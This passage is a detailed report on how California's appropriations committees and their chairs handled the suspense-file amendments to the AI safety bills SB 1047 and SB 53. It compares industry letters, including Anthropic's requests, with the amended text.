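# California's appropriations committee chairs and the suspense-file amendments to SB 1047 and SB 53

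## How the suspense file works, and who chaired the two committees

The California Legislature has two houses, a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, and each has an appropriations committee that reviews what bills would cost the state. A bill goes first to the policy committee for its subject. If it carries a cost, it must then pass the appropriations committee before the full house can vote on it. The other house repeats the process. Most bills above a fairly low cost threshold go onto a list called the suspense file. Twice a year, each committee decides all the bills on its list at a single hearing, where the chair reads out the results without debate. Some bills pass, some pass with amendments, and the rest do not advance.

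Two AI safety bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, went through this procedure in consecutive years. Both times, Senator Anna Caballero chaired the Senate committee and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks chaired the Assembly committee.

SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of "covered models", AI models that met the bill's size and cost thresholds, to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. The bill passed both committees and both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

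SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Legislature reuses bill numbers every two-year session, so the "SB 53" on the Assembly committee's August 2024 suspense list is an unrelated bill on firearm storage by Senator Anthony Portantino.

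### From the cost threshold to the floor

The two houses set different cost thresholds for the suspense file. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025-26, which Caballero signed as chair, a bill goes to the file if it would cost $50,000 or more in any one fiscal year from the General Fund (the state's main account) or from private funds. The threshold is $150,000 for special funds, which the state reserves for particular purposes. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set the threshold at $150,000 from any source.

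Besides spending, the Senate committee counts "cost pressures" and lost revenue, and it disregards income that would offset the cost. The Assembly committee counts revenue gains as well as losses, and it generally sends to the file any bill whose main purpose is to create a task force, a commission or a study. A bill can meet these thresholds by giving a state agency less than one full-time job's worth of new work.

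Committee staff first write an analysis of the bill's fiscal effect, which is public by the time of the hearing. The author then presents the bill and witnesses testify. Both committees ask speakers to keep to costs, and the Senate committee lets them discuss policy only if a member raises it. An author who expects the bill to go to the file can skip the presentation. A majority of the members present then votes to move the bill to the file "without prejudice", in the Assembly's phrase.

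The next steps happen out of public view. Neither set of rules includes criteria for choosing among the bills on the file or requires anyone to record reasons. In the Senate, the chair may bring a suspended bill before the committee on two days' notice. Only a vote of the committee or the full Senate can move the bill to the floor, so a bill that nobody brings up dies. The Assembly committee takes up its list before the fiscal committee deadline, under the heading "For Vote Only". It hears no testimony then, and authors need not attend.

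At the Assembly hearing of 29 August 2025, Wicks had 261 Senate bills to get through, in alphabetical order by author, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). She took one motion and one second on the first bill and, without objection, applied them to every later bill that was to pass. For each bill she read out the number, the senator, a brief description of the subject and the result. The secretary called the roll only on SB 79, a housing bill by Wiener, which passed the committee with eight votes. At the end Wicks said that 190 bills, or 73 per cent, had moved to the floor. She announced most of the others as "hold in committee", without giving a reason. Some became "two-year bills", which can come back in the second year of the session. California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees’ Actions* describes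 this label as a second and more recent way of holding a measure.

The decisions clearly predated the hearing. Wicks said she had reviewed all 261 bills with the state's budget in mind, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) most likely began as her script. Its entry for SB 328, a bill on hazardous-waste fees, includes a first-person remark about wanting to be added as a co-author, which Wicks made aloud when she reached that bill.

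Scripted results can still change during the hearing. On 15 August 2024, when the list had 315 bills, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) records Wicks announcing that SB 1233, on spaying and neutering animals, would be held, then, after a pause, that it would pass with amendments. She also reversed the result for SB 1238, on psychiatric facilities, and called the earlier announcement a mistake, but the committee's published list for that day, *Suspense File* (2024), still shows the bill as held. In 2025, Wicks read out SB 716, on broadband, as passing, but the result sheet lists it as a two-year bill. Anyone tracing a bill through these hearings has to check the list against the transcript.

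The text of the amendments is published even later, so on the day of the vote the public has only the chair's one-line description of the changes. At the 2024 hearing, held on a Thursday, Wicks said most of the amended text would be online on Monday. At the 2025 hearing, held on a Friday, she said to expect it on Tuesday or later.

### Reading the announcements

Wicks ended most of her "do pass" announcements with "A roll call", "B roll call" or "Republicans not voting". These phrases replace a spoken vote. The Assembly committee's rules allow it to pass a bill by substituting an earlier roll call. Members may add or change their own votes until the committee adjourns, provided the outcome stays the same.

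The rules do not define "A" and "B", but the pattern of use makes the meaning fairly clear. On 29 August 2025 all eleven bills by Republican senators that passed went out on an A roll call, as did many uncontroversial bills by Democrats. B roll calls went to matters such as immigration policy and public campaign financing. So "A" appears to mean that both parties vote aye, and "B" that Democrats vote aye and Republicans no. The third phrase explains itself: the Republicans abstain, and under the rules a member who stays silent goes down as not voting. SB 1047 left the committee on a B roll call in 2024 and SB 53 with Republicans not voting in 2025. (The 2024 transcript is machine-made and often turns "a B roll call" into "AB roll call".)

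In the suspense-file process, the labels on amendments are the main public clue to who changed a bill. Author's amendments are changes that the bill's author submits. Both committees require the author's signature and set a deadline before the hearing, and the Senate committee sets separate deadlines for bills on the suspense file. Committee amendments are changes that the committee's staff draft and the committee adopts.

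A signature is good evidence that the author accepted a change but much weaker evidence of whose idea it was, since a senator who expects the bill to die otherwise has a strong reason to sign. The label also doesn't show whether a company, a state agency or a colleague asked for the wording.

"As amended" is the hardest label to interpret when it appears alone. Wicks did not use it strictly for committee amendments, although California Globe recognises only two kinds of amendment, the author's and the committee's, which would suggest that an unlabelled change is the committee's. In August 2024 she announced that SB 1098, on a rail corridor, had passed "as amended" and added that the author had requested some of the amendments. In August 2025 she used the term "committee amendments" for only two bills. One of them, SB 24, on what utilities may charge their customers for, had author's amendments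 on one point and committee amendments on another. Many more bills passed simply "as amended", including SB 371, on insurance for ride-hailing companies. One of its amendments made the bill contingent on AB 1340, Wicks's own bill, taking effect, and neither the transcript nor the result sheet shows who wanted that.

The 2024 result list doesn't show whether a bill's amendments were the author's. It has "Do pass as amended" even for bills whose changes Wicks had announced as the author's, beginning with SB 571, the first on the list. Only her spoken announcements record the distinction. She announced SB 1047 with "author's amendments" and, a year later, SB 53 "as amended".

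### The two chairs

Both chairs are Democrats, Caballero from Merced in the Central Valley and Wicks from the Berkeley area. Wicks is best known for housing legislation. *Who is Buffy Wicks?* (Neely, 2026) describes her as a four-term legislator and Wiener's partner on pro-housing bills, and counts 56 bills under her name in the 2025-26 session. She was chair by spring 2024, when she ran the suspense hearing on Assembly bills. Caballero chaired the Senate committee under Mike McGuire, then President pro Tempore, the Senate's leader.

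Committee chairs owe their posts to the leader of their house, the Speaker in the Assembly or the President pro Tempore in the Senate. In *New State Senate Committee Assignments*, the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, a business group, calls chairs "key gatekeepers" with authority to advance or halt legislation. But they are not fully independent, because the leader can replace them. *With 30 Days Left, Monique Limón Decides What Moves* (McCormick, 2026) credits Limón, McGuire's successor as Senate leader, rather than any committee chair, with control over hundreds of bills in the last month of the 2026 session.

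Both chairs have described in general terms how they choose bills. After the August 2024 hearings, Caballero told CapRadio, the Sacramento public radio station, that with the state in deficit the committee had looked for less expensive bills and in many cases offered amendments to cut costs. "It's an inexact process," she said. Wicks opened her hearings in both years by talking about the tight budget. She also told CapRadio that the committee had given priority to a group of reparations bills, some of them expensive, so cost was not the only test. She said many legislators wanted AI rules that set some guardrails without stifling innovation and the growth that comes with it.

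Each chair also writes bills, which have to pass the other chair's committee. The Assembly result sheets show that all twelve of Caballero's bills on the file passed Wicks's committee in August 2024, eight of them with amendments. All thirteen passed in August 2025, ten of them unchanged. Wiener got nine of twelve bills through the same committee in 2024 and eight of ten in 2025.

Caballero's record before Wicks does not establish that the two chairs traded favours. Monique Limón, who later became the Senate's leader, also had all seven of her bills advance in 2025, after losing two of thirteen the year before. An appropriations chair knows better than most senators what a bill needs to survive, and may write less expensive ones. Wicks announced only three of the eight amended bills in 2024 as carrying author's amendments, and Caballero may not have welcomed the changes to the other five.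 Evidence of a trade would also have to include how Wicks's bills fared before Caballero. CapRadio reported that one of them, which would have made online platforms pay news outlets for their content, advanced in August 2024, but one bill is too few to show a pattern. The arrangement gives each chair a reason to treat the other well, but ordinary competence would explain the count equally well.

Caballero no longer chairs Senate Appropriations. On 23 December 2025 Limón, who had become President pro Tempore, appointed Senator Sabrina Cervantes of Riverside to the post from 1 February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Senator Sabrina Cervantes Appointed Senate Appropriations Committee Chair* (2025). Caballero moved to the Agriculture Committee. The Office of Senator Monique Limón's *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments* gives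 no reason for the switch. It was part of a new leader's reshuffle of the whole Senate, and nothing ties it to the AI bills. In her own statement, in Westside Connect's *Senator Anna M. Caballero named chair of the Senate Committee on Agriculture*, Caballero thanked McGuire for trusting her as Appropriations chair and stressed how much farming matters to her district.

Wicks was still chair in August 2026. A new two-year session opened on 7 December 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that Speaker Robert Rivas and Limón were still leading the two houses. No change to either appropriations chair had become public by then.

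### Secrecy and the budget

Critics of the suspense file mostly object to its lack of transparency. CapRadio calls the process "somewhat opaque" because the committees can hold a bill without much public debate. *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations*, by the cycling advocacy group CalBike, calls the file a "seemingly undemocratic quirk" of the Legislature. If the committee never brings a popular bill to a vote, legislators do not have to vote against it, and its supporters hear no argument they could answer.

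The case for the suspense file is that someone has to consider the bills together. Policy committees approve bills one at a time, and a state short of money cannot pay for all of them, even if each is affordable on its own. Holding the bills until a single date lets the appropriations committee compare their costs, which is roughly how Wicks described the job in both years. The process is also partly public, since the staff analysis is published and witnesses can speak at the first hearing.

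That defence works well for a bill held because the state cannot afford it, but less well for amendments to policy. Under its own rules, the Assembly committee considers "all of a bill's effects and implications", but authors and witnesses may discuss only the fiscal ones at a regular hearing. The committee can therefore rewrite a provision on grounds that nobody has argued in front of it. On 29 August 2025, for example, it lowered the proposed cap on car dealers' paperwork fees to $260, which has no obvious bearing on the state budget.

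## SB 1047 in the Senate committee and the opposition letters, May to August 2024

SB 1047 reached Caballero's Appropriations Committee after two Senate policy committees passed it in April, by 9–0 and 11–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Wiener amended the bill again on 30 April, and the Appropriations staff then estimated its cost.

### The cost estimate and the May amendments

Most of the bill's cost came from the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology that would receive developers' safety certifications and issue guidance, and CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research. The department estimated one-time costs of more than $7 million and ongoing costs, evidently per year, of more than $9 million, according to the staff analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). It expected to need 26 staff, two of them temporary,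 and outside consultants. These figures covered only the first stages of CalCompute, so a working cluster would have cost more.

Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and staff also estimated the court and jail costs of perjury cases. Four perjury trials a year, at two days each, would cost the courts $66,400. Jailing one person for three years would cost a county $87,000. On policy, staff commented only that several AI bills that year would require duplicative work and could lead to inconsistent recommendations to the Legislature.

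The department's costs alone were far above the Senate's $50,000 threshold for the suspense file, and the committee placed the bill there on 6 May. Wiener was a substitute member that day, sitting in for Senator Angelique Ashby. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) shows that he waived his presentation. The only witness, a lobbyist for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, supported the bill, and nobody spoke against it. Caballero moved it to the file "without objection", which LegiScan records as a 7–0 vote. The committee has seven seats, so that count appears to include Wiener, though the step was routine and his vote made no difference. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for 16 May lists Ashby as a member again, so Wiener had no vote on the amendments.

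On 16 May Caballero announced that the bill would pass with amendments deleting "specified provisions" on the Frontier Model Division. She attributed the amendments to the bill's author, according to the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The addendum to the staff analysis also lists them as "Author Amendments". Neither Caballero nor the staff said which provisions were deleted.

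A comparison of the bill before and after suggests that they were small. Under the April text, the Division had to:

- summarise developers' certifications and publish anonymised incident reports
- advise the Attorney General on violations and the Governor on AI emergencies
- issue safety guidance and set up an optional accreditation scheme
- charge fees and draft model jury instructions.

All of these duties remained in the bill after the May hearing. Accreditation was still there when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill in June, and the others appear in the 3 July text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024). Two lesser duties were gone by July: giving the Legislature technical advice on AI bills when asked, and issuing guidance by July 2026 on the technical thresholds for coverage and exemption. The May amendments probably removed one or both, though the June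 amendments could have done so instead.

It is unclear how much this saved, because the addendum replaced the department's dollar figures with the phrase "significant one-time costs and ongoing costs". Staff kept the estimate for jail costs, which means the perjury penalty was still in the bill.

Cost is still the most likely reason for the change. Caballero opened the hearing by thanking colleagues who had worked to make their bills cheaper. The same morning, her committee removed a registry at the Department of Technology from SB 942, a bill on labelling AI-generated content. It passed at least four other AI bills, despite the staff's worry about duplication, and held one, Ashby's SB 970.

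The California Senate Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 by 5–0, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024), which doesn't name the members who voted. The two who didn't vote were most likely the committee's Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, in which case Caballero voted aye. Tech Policy Press reports that the full Senate passed the bill by 32–1 on 21 May, but that total doesn't show how she voted on the floor.

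### The coalition letter of 8 May

A letter setting out the industry's case against the bill reached the committee two days after the only hearing at which opponents could have testified. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce signed it for ten organisations, including TechNet, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The Software and Information Industry Association has published the letter (SIIA, 2024).

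Much of the letter concerned the "limited duty exemption". Under the April text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training a model, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability meant the ability to help cause mass casualties with weapons such as biological weapons, or at least $500 million in damage by certain other means. Earlier versions had called the same step a "positive safety determination", and the coalition called the renaming "a distinction without a difference". The coalition also pointed out that a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

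The coalition had a good argument about coverage. The April text applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as the largest models of the time used. It also applied to any model that could be expected to perform as well as one of that size, which a developer would have had trouble judging in advance. The coalition added that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small model built for harm could be more dangerous than a large one.

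Another objection was that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to modify, could be liable for uses they did not control. The coalition wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. It objected to prison for perjury, court-ordered deletion of models, and fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, or 30 per cent for repeat violations. It also wanted the state to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, finished its own guidelines.

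Only the last paragraph of the coalition's letter dealt with state finances, the one subject on which the committee takes testimony. The coalition predicted costs of "tens of millions of dollars", which the department's own figures would reach within two years, and warned that a hostile climate for AI would cost the state future tax revenue.

Eight days after the coalition's letter complained of the Division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview", the Division lost some of its duties. But the coalition had not asked for those particular cuts, and the committee had a budget reason to want them. The other features of the Division that the coalition objected to were still in the bill when it left the Senate.

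The larger changes came in the Assembly in June. The text of 5 June, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), dropped the test of similar performance. It limited the bill to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and it replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", adding that this did not mean full certainty. Later that month the Privacy Committee removed the limited duty exemption. In their analysis, its staff quoted the Chamber's complaint that developers had to judge a model before it existed, and agreed that the arrangement was confusing. The opposition's arguments therefore had some effect at the policy committee stage.

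### The venture capitalists' letter to Wicks

By the first full week of August, the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which put it on its own suspense file. On 6 August, Bobby Franklin, president of the National Venture Capital Association, wrote to Wicks on the association's behalf to oppose the bill (NVCA, 2024).

Franklin began by writing that over 4,200 AI startups in California had raised $159 billion in venture capital since 2020, and that more than 850 had raised $31 billion in 2024. He wrote that these companies create well-paid jobs and produce large tax receipts when they go public. California had a deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so "even a slight migration" of startups could reduce its revenue.

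This was a sensible argument to put to an appropriations chair, whose committee counts lost revenue as a cost. But Franklin did not estimate how many startups would leave or what the state would lose. Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), which the Chamber's foundation hosts, adds that moving to another state could be attractive because other AI centres already exist and the move is cheaper than going overseas. This makes relocation plausible but does not show that SB 1047 would cause it. The bill also defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention where the company was based, so a company that moved to Texas and kept selling in California might well have had the same duties.

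The letter's second main argument was that the bill conflicted with federal rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to notify the federal government when training models that posed serious risks, and to share their safety test results. NIST was also writing guidelines. Franklin expected a "patchwork" of state laws and confusion over which standards applied. But he named no federal duty that a developer would break by obeying SB 1047, and under the July text, developers had to consider NIST's guidance. The objection is stronger as a complaint about duplication, since companies would have had to report to two governments.

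### Franklin's objections and the July text

Franklin's more specific objections were to an outdated version of the bill. He quoted the "reasonably exclude the possibility" passage as the standard developers had to meet, but Wiener had replaced that wording on 5 June, two months earlier, and the exemption it belonged to was also gone. In the 3 July text, then before Wicks's committee, the operative standard was whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. The words "hazardous capabilities" still appeared, undefined, in three places: a clause on safety testing, the definition of an employee for whistleblowing, and the instructions for juries. Franklin also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the bill had moved it to the Government Operations Agency in June.

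He was probably working from the coalition's letter of 8 May. Both letters predict confusion over standards and "additional burdens on AI developers" in nearly identical sentences, and both describe the fines in the same words. CalChamber, which had led the coalition, also used old material. On 9 August it told its members that the bill required a "positive safety determination", a term that its own letter had described as replaced in April.

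His objections to the penalties were more accurate. He gave the fines as up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. By July the bill applied the same percentages to the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill also included what he called a "kill switch". Developers had to be able to shut a model down fully, and a court could order a shutdown, but only if the model had already caused harm or loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

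Criminal liability was also disputed. The July text still required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and a false certificate could have led to prison. But perjury requires knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. Franklin also wrote that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards", but the bill did not require this. The certificate had to describe the harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

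His better objection was that developers would answer for a model after release even if someone else removed its protections. The July text did require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm from altered copies, including copies that others had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). A developer's responsibility ended only when the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount needed for the bill to cover the original model. In the analysis that CalMatters reproduces, the Privacy Committee's own staff cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, and wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. To address this, the committee let the Division adjust the limit from 2027.

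### Startups and the $100 million threshold

Franklin's own figures count against his central claim that compliance would fall hardest on small teams with few resources. If 4,200 startups raised $159 billion, the average was about $38 million each over more than four years. A covered model needed more than $100 million of computing power for a single training run. A few companies in his total had raised billions, which pulls the average up, so a typical startup would have been even further from the threshold.

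The July text left one gap by setting no minimum cost for fine-tuning. A company also became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an existing covered model, however little it spent. At the price implied by the main threshold, $100 million for 10^26 operations, such a run would cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. A well-funded startup could have afforded that, but very few would have spent that much on fine-tuning in 2024, and no covered model was yet known to exist.

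Supporters had answered the point about startups before NVCA raised it. In the spring Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the "vast majority of AI startups" would have no new duties, because the bill covered only a handful of developers whose models cost over $100 million. Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group and one of the bill's sponsors, said the same. At that stage the $100 million was their estimate of what such models cost, and the June amendment made it a legal threshold. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", citing the threshold as one reason.

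Supporters also argued the bill would help startups. CalCompute would give them access to computing power, and cloud companies and developers of covered models would have to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, said small companies were at a disadvantage because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. Franklin did not mention CalCompute or the pricing requirement in his letter.

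These replies address the direct burden but not an indirect one. Many startups build on models that larger companies release openly. If liability for altered copies made those companies less willing to publish, startups would lose models they depend on even if the bill didn't cover them. The coalition had warned in May that the bill would deter open-source releases, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument in *Fortune* on the day Franklin wrote to Wicks. Franklin barely used this argument, though it was probably the strongest one available for the startups he represented.

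### The veto request of 12 September

After both houses passed the bill, Franklin wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it. By then the August amendments had removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. In the new letter, NVCA (2024) objected to "regulatory inconsistency and uncertainty, high compliance costs, and significant liability risks", asked California to follow federal guidance, and warned again that investment and tax revenue would go elsewhere. NVCA dropped its earlier references to the quoted standard, the certificates, the threat of prison, the fines, the "kill switch" and the investment figures.

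The amendments had met only some of the objections that Franklin dropped. The bill no longer included the perjury penalty, so he had no reason to raise it. But the final bill still required developers to be able to shut down a covered model, and he dropped that objection too. The objections he kept were general enough to fit almost any version of the bill. Some were also four months old. His warning that investment would move to "other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S." repeats the coalition's letter of 8 May word for word.

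## The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and Anthropic's requests

On 23 July 2024, two weeks before Franklin wrote to Wicks for the venture capitalists, Anthropic sent Wicks a seven-page letter about SB 1047. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops some of the most powerful AI models, so the bill would have regulated it directly. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill "in its current form" but would if the Legislature made a long list of changes. Hank Dempsey, its lead on state and local policy, signed the letter and sent a copy to Wiener.

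Anthropic agreed with the bill's premise. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it thought companies had too little incentive to manage the risk. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", under which developers would have safety and security protocols, tell the public honestly how those protocols work, and have a reason to make them effective. It blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions outside that core.

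### Liability in place of pre-harm enforcement

Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek penalties from a developer that broke any of the bill's main rules, even if nobody had been hurt. Those rules included detailed requirements for what a protocol had to contain. Anthropic thought this approach was premature because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic doubted that a new state office with no experience building advanced AI models would do better.

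Anthropic proposed instead that any company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to write and publish a protocol, but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Most of the pressure on developers would come from liability after a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. If a flaw in the protocol materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

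Anthropic defended this last point by comparing AI models to laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, since it had no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

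Deterrence of this kind works only on companies that believe a catastrophe could happen. Anthropic counted that as an advantage because sceptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". However, most of the risk would fall on the public, and a company facing claims for mass casualties might not be able to pay them. Those are standard reasons for enforcing safety rules before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's best reply was that enforcing the wrong rules doesn't protect the public either, and its trouble with its own policy was evidence that nobody yet knew the right ones.

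Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 only if the Legislature made all the changes the company had requested. If the Legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the bill.

### The decision of 15 August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file on 7 August and passed it with amendments on 15 August by a vote of 11–3, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly wrote those amendments into the bill on 19 August. It amended the bill again on the floor on 22 August, and the committee had no formal part in those changes.

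In the CalMatters transcript, Wicks announced in one sentence that the bill would pass "with author's amendments to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to "narrow the scope" of the CalCompute provisions. The term "author's amendments" shows only that Wiener had submitted the changes.

Wicks's description left out most of the changes. Wiener's press release that day began with two she had not mentioned, the removal of criminal penalties for perjury and the abolition of the Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote a longer list. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also includes new limits on civil penalties, a new standard of care, a cost threshold for fine-tuning and the removal of the pricing rules.

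Wicks's statement about SB 1047 was accurate, and chairs have to be brief when they have 315 bills to get through. But for several other bills that day, she named one or two amendments and added that there were "other changes". She did not add this for SB 1047, so someone who heard only her announcement would not have known that the amendments had removed the bill's regulator.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

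The table compares the 3 July text, from LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with Anthropic's requests and the committee amendments. Calvin's list of 15 August already included every change in the fourth column, so the floor amendments a week later introduced none of them.

| Provision | Text of 3 July | Anthropic's request | After the committee amendments | Result |
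|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | Civil penalties for violations, with or without harm | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties only if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat; court orders still available | Partly granted |
| Frontier Model Division | New office under a five-member board | Abolish it; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | Division abolished; agency sets the threshold, safety guidance and rules for auditors; board grows to nine | Partly granted |
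| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | Count the protocol's quality when judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as a factor | Granted |
| Perjury | Annual certificate under penalty of perjury | Remove | Statement of compliance, with no perjury penalty | Granted |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required for customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model | Remove | Still required | Refused |
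| Uniform pricing | Public price schedules for computing power and covered models | Remove | Removed | Granted |
| Whistleblowers | Duties for developers, contractors and subcontractors | Drop contractors; protect only reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol | Contractors may rely on the developer's reporting process | Partly granted |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Minimum cost of $10 million | Partly granted |
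| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |

The amendments restricted civil penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state penalise a company that published no protocol or lied about the one it had. Under the amended bill, the state could fine a developer for either violation only if it also caused harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

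In other ways the state kept more control than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had hoped that abolishing the Division would end the state's safety guidance, but the Government Operations Agency would still issue it. The new rules for auditors would also be binding, whereas the Division could only have offered them guidance. Anthropic's letter did not discuss the annual third-party audits, which stayed in SB 1047. SB 53 lost its own audit requirement a year later.

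The new threshold for fine-tuning closed the gap that the July text had left. Calvin added that no agency would be able to change the $10 million figure. Anthropic's formula also gives $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but it gives $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. A company that spent $50 million fine-tuning the more expensive model would therefore have been exempt from the bill's duties under Anthropic's version, but probably not under Wiener's.

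thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explained that, below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible for altered copies of its model. This had been Franklin's best objection, and the amendments only partly addressed it. Calvin wrote that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. The developer would not be at fault if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

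The amendments left out two of Anthropic's requests. According to thezvi's summary, the amended bill still covers anyone who rents out a very large computing cluster, though Anthropic had argued that the customer checks duplicated federal requirements. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) includes the 72-hour deadline in its summary of the bill, and Calvin listed no change to it. Anthropic had argued that such a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

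Anthropic also got several of its smaller requests:

- Developers would record their specific safety tests before releasing a model, instead of describing them before training it.
- They would publish their protocols with sensitive passages removed.
- They would keep a copy for five years after withdrawing the model, according to Fortune (2024).

Anthropic had asked that courts lose the power to order a model's deletion, and that developers instead keep a minimal number of copies under high security. The amended bill no longer named deletion or full shutdown as remedies, but it did not adopt the proposal for secured copies. Calvin listed nothing on Anthropic's requests to exempt authorised military and intelligence operations and to remove a catch-all category of "other grave harms".

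It is harder to say how many of these changes Anthropic caused. The $10 million threshold is the clearest sign of its influence, because the same figure appears in its letter. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had objected in May to the perjury penalty and the Division's powers, and Calvin credited the removal of the pricing rules to feedback from "startups and larger companies". A few amendments made the bill stricter in ways Anthropic had not requested. One let the Attorney General seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Another narrowed an exception for harms that a model enabled with public information, limiting it to information an ordinary person could reasonably find.

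### Which changes saved money

Cost is a more plausible explanation for removing the Frontier Model Division than for the other amendments. In May the Department of Technology had estimated that running the Division and the first stages of CalCompute would cost more than $9 million a year. Removing a state body from a bill was also a common amendment on 15 August. Wicks announced that SB 571 would pass without a role for the Air Resources Board in a working group, and SB 615 without the state's recycling department.

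Abolishing the Division would probably have saved less than that figure suggests. The July text required it to charge developers enough in fees to cover its reasonable costs, and the Assembly committee counts new revenue as well as spending. The state might still have had to cover the Division's costs at first, because no covered model was yet known to exist and the Division could spend its fees only after the Legislature appropriated them. Some of the work would also have continued elsewhere, since the Government Operations Agency would take over three of the Division's main tasks and developers would send their protocols, audit reports and compliance statements to the Attorney General.

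CalCompute is a weaker case. Under the July text, the project could not begin until the Legislature funded it in a budget, so the bill did not commit the state to paying for it. The amendments moved it to the University of California. A smaller project might have cost less, and the committee stopped SB 893, a bill for an AI research hub, at the same hearing.

Ending the perjury penalty would have saved very little, going by the Senate staff's estimates of court and jail costs.

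Most of the other changes had no obvious effect on state spending. Applying a "reasonable care" standard costs a court about as much as applying "reasonable assurance", and the pricing rules governed what companies told their customers. The limit on civil penalties might have cost the state money, since it would have reduced the fines collected as well as the Attorney General's caseload.

The changes to another AI bill that day were more clearly meant to save money. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) reports that legislators limited a bill against algorithmic discrimination to employment "in an attempt to reduce costs". It had also covered housing, health and other fields. The bill was not on Wicks's list of Senate bills, so Caballero's committee must have handled it. For SB 1047, savings explain the removal of the Division and perhaps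 the CalCompute changes. The rest of the package looks like a policy settlement that Wiener made before the committee voted.

### Weakened or made workable

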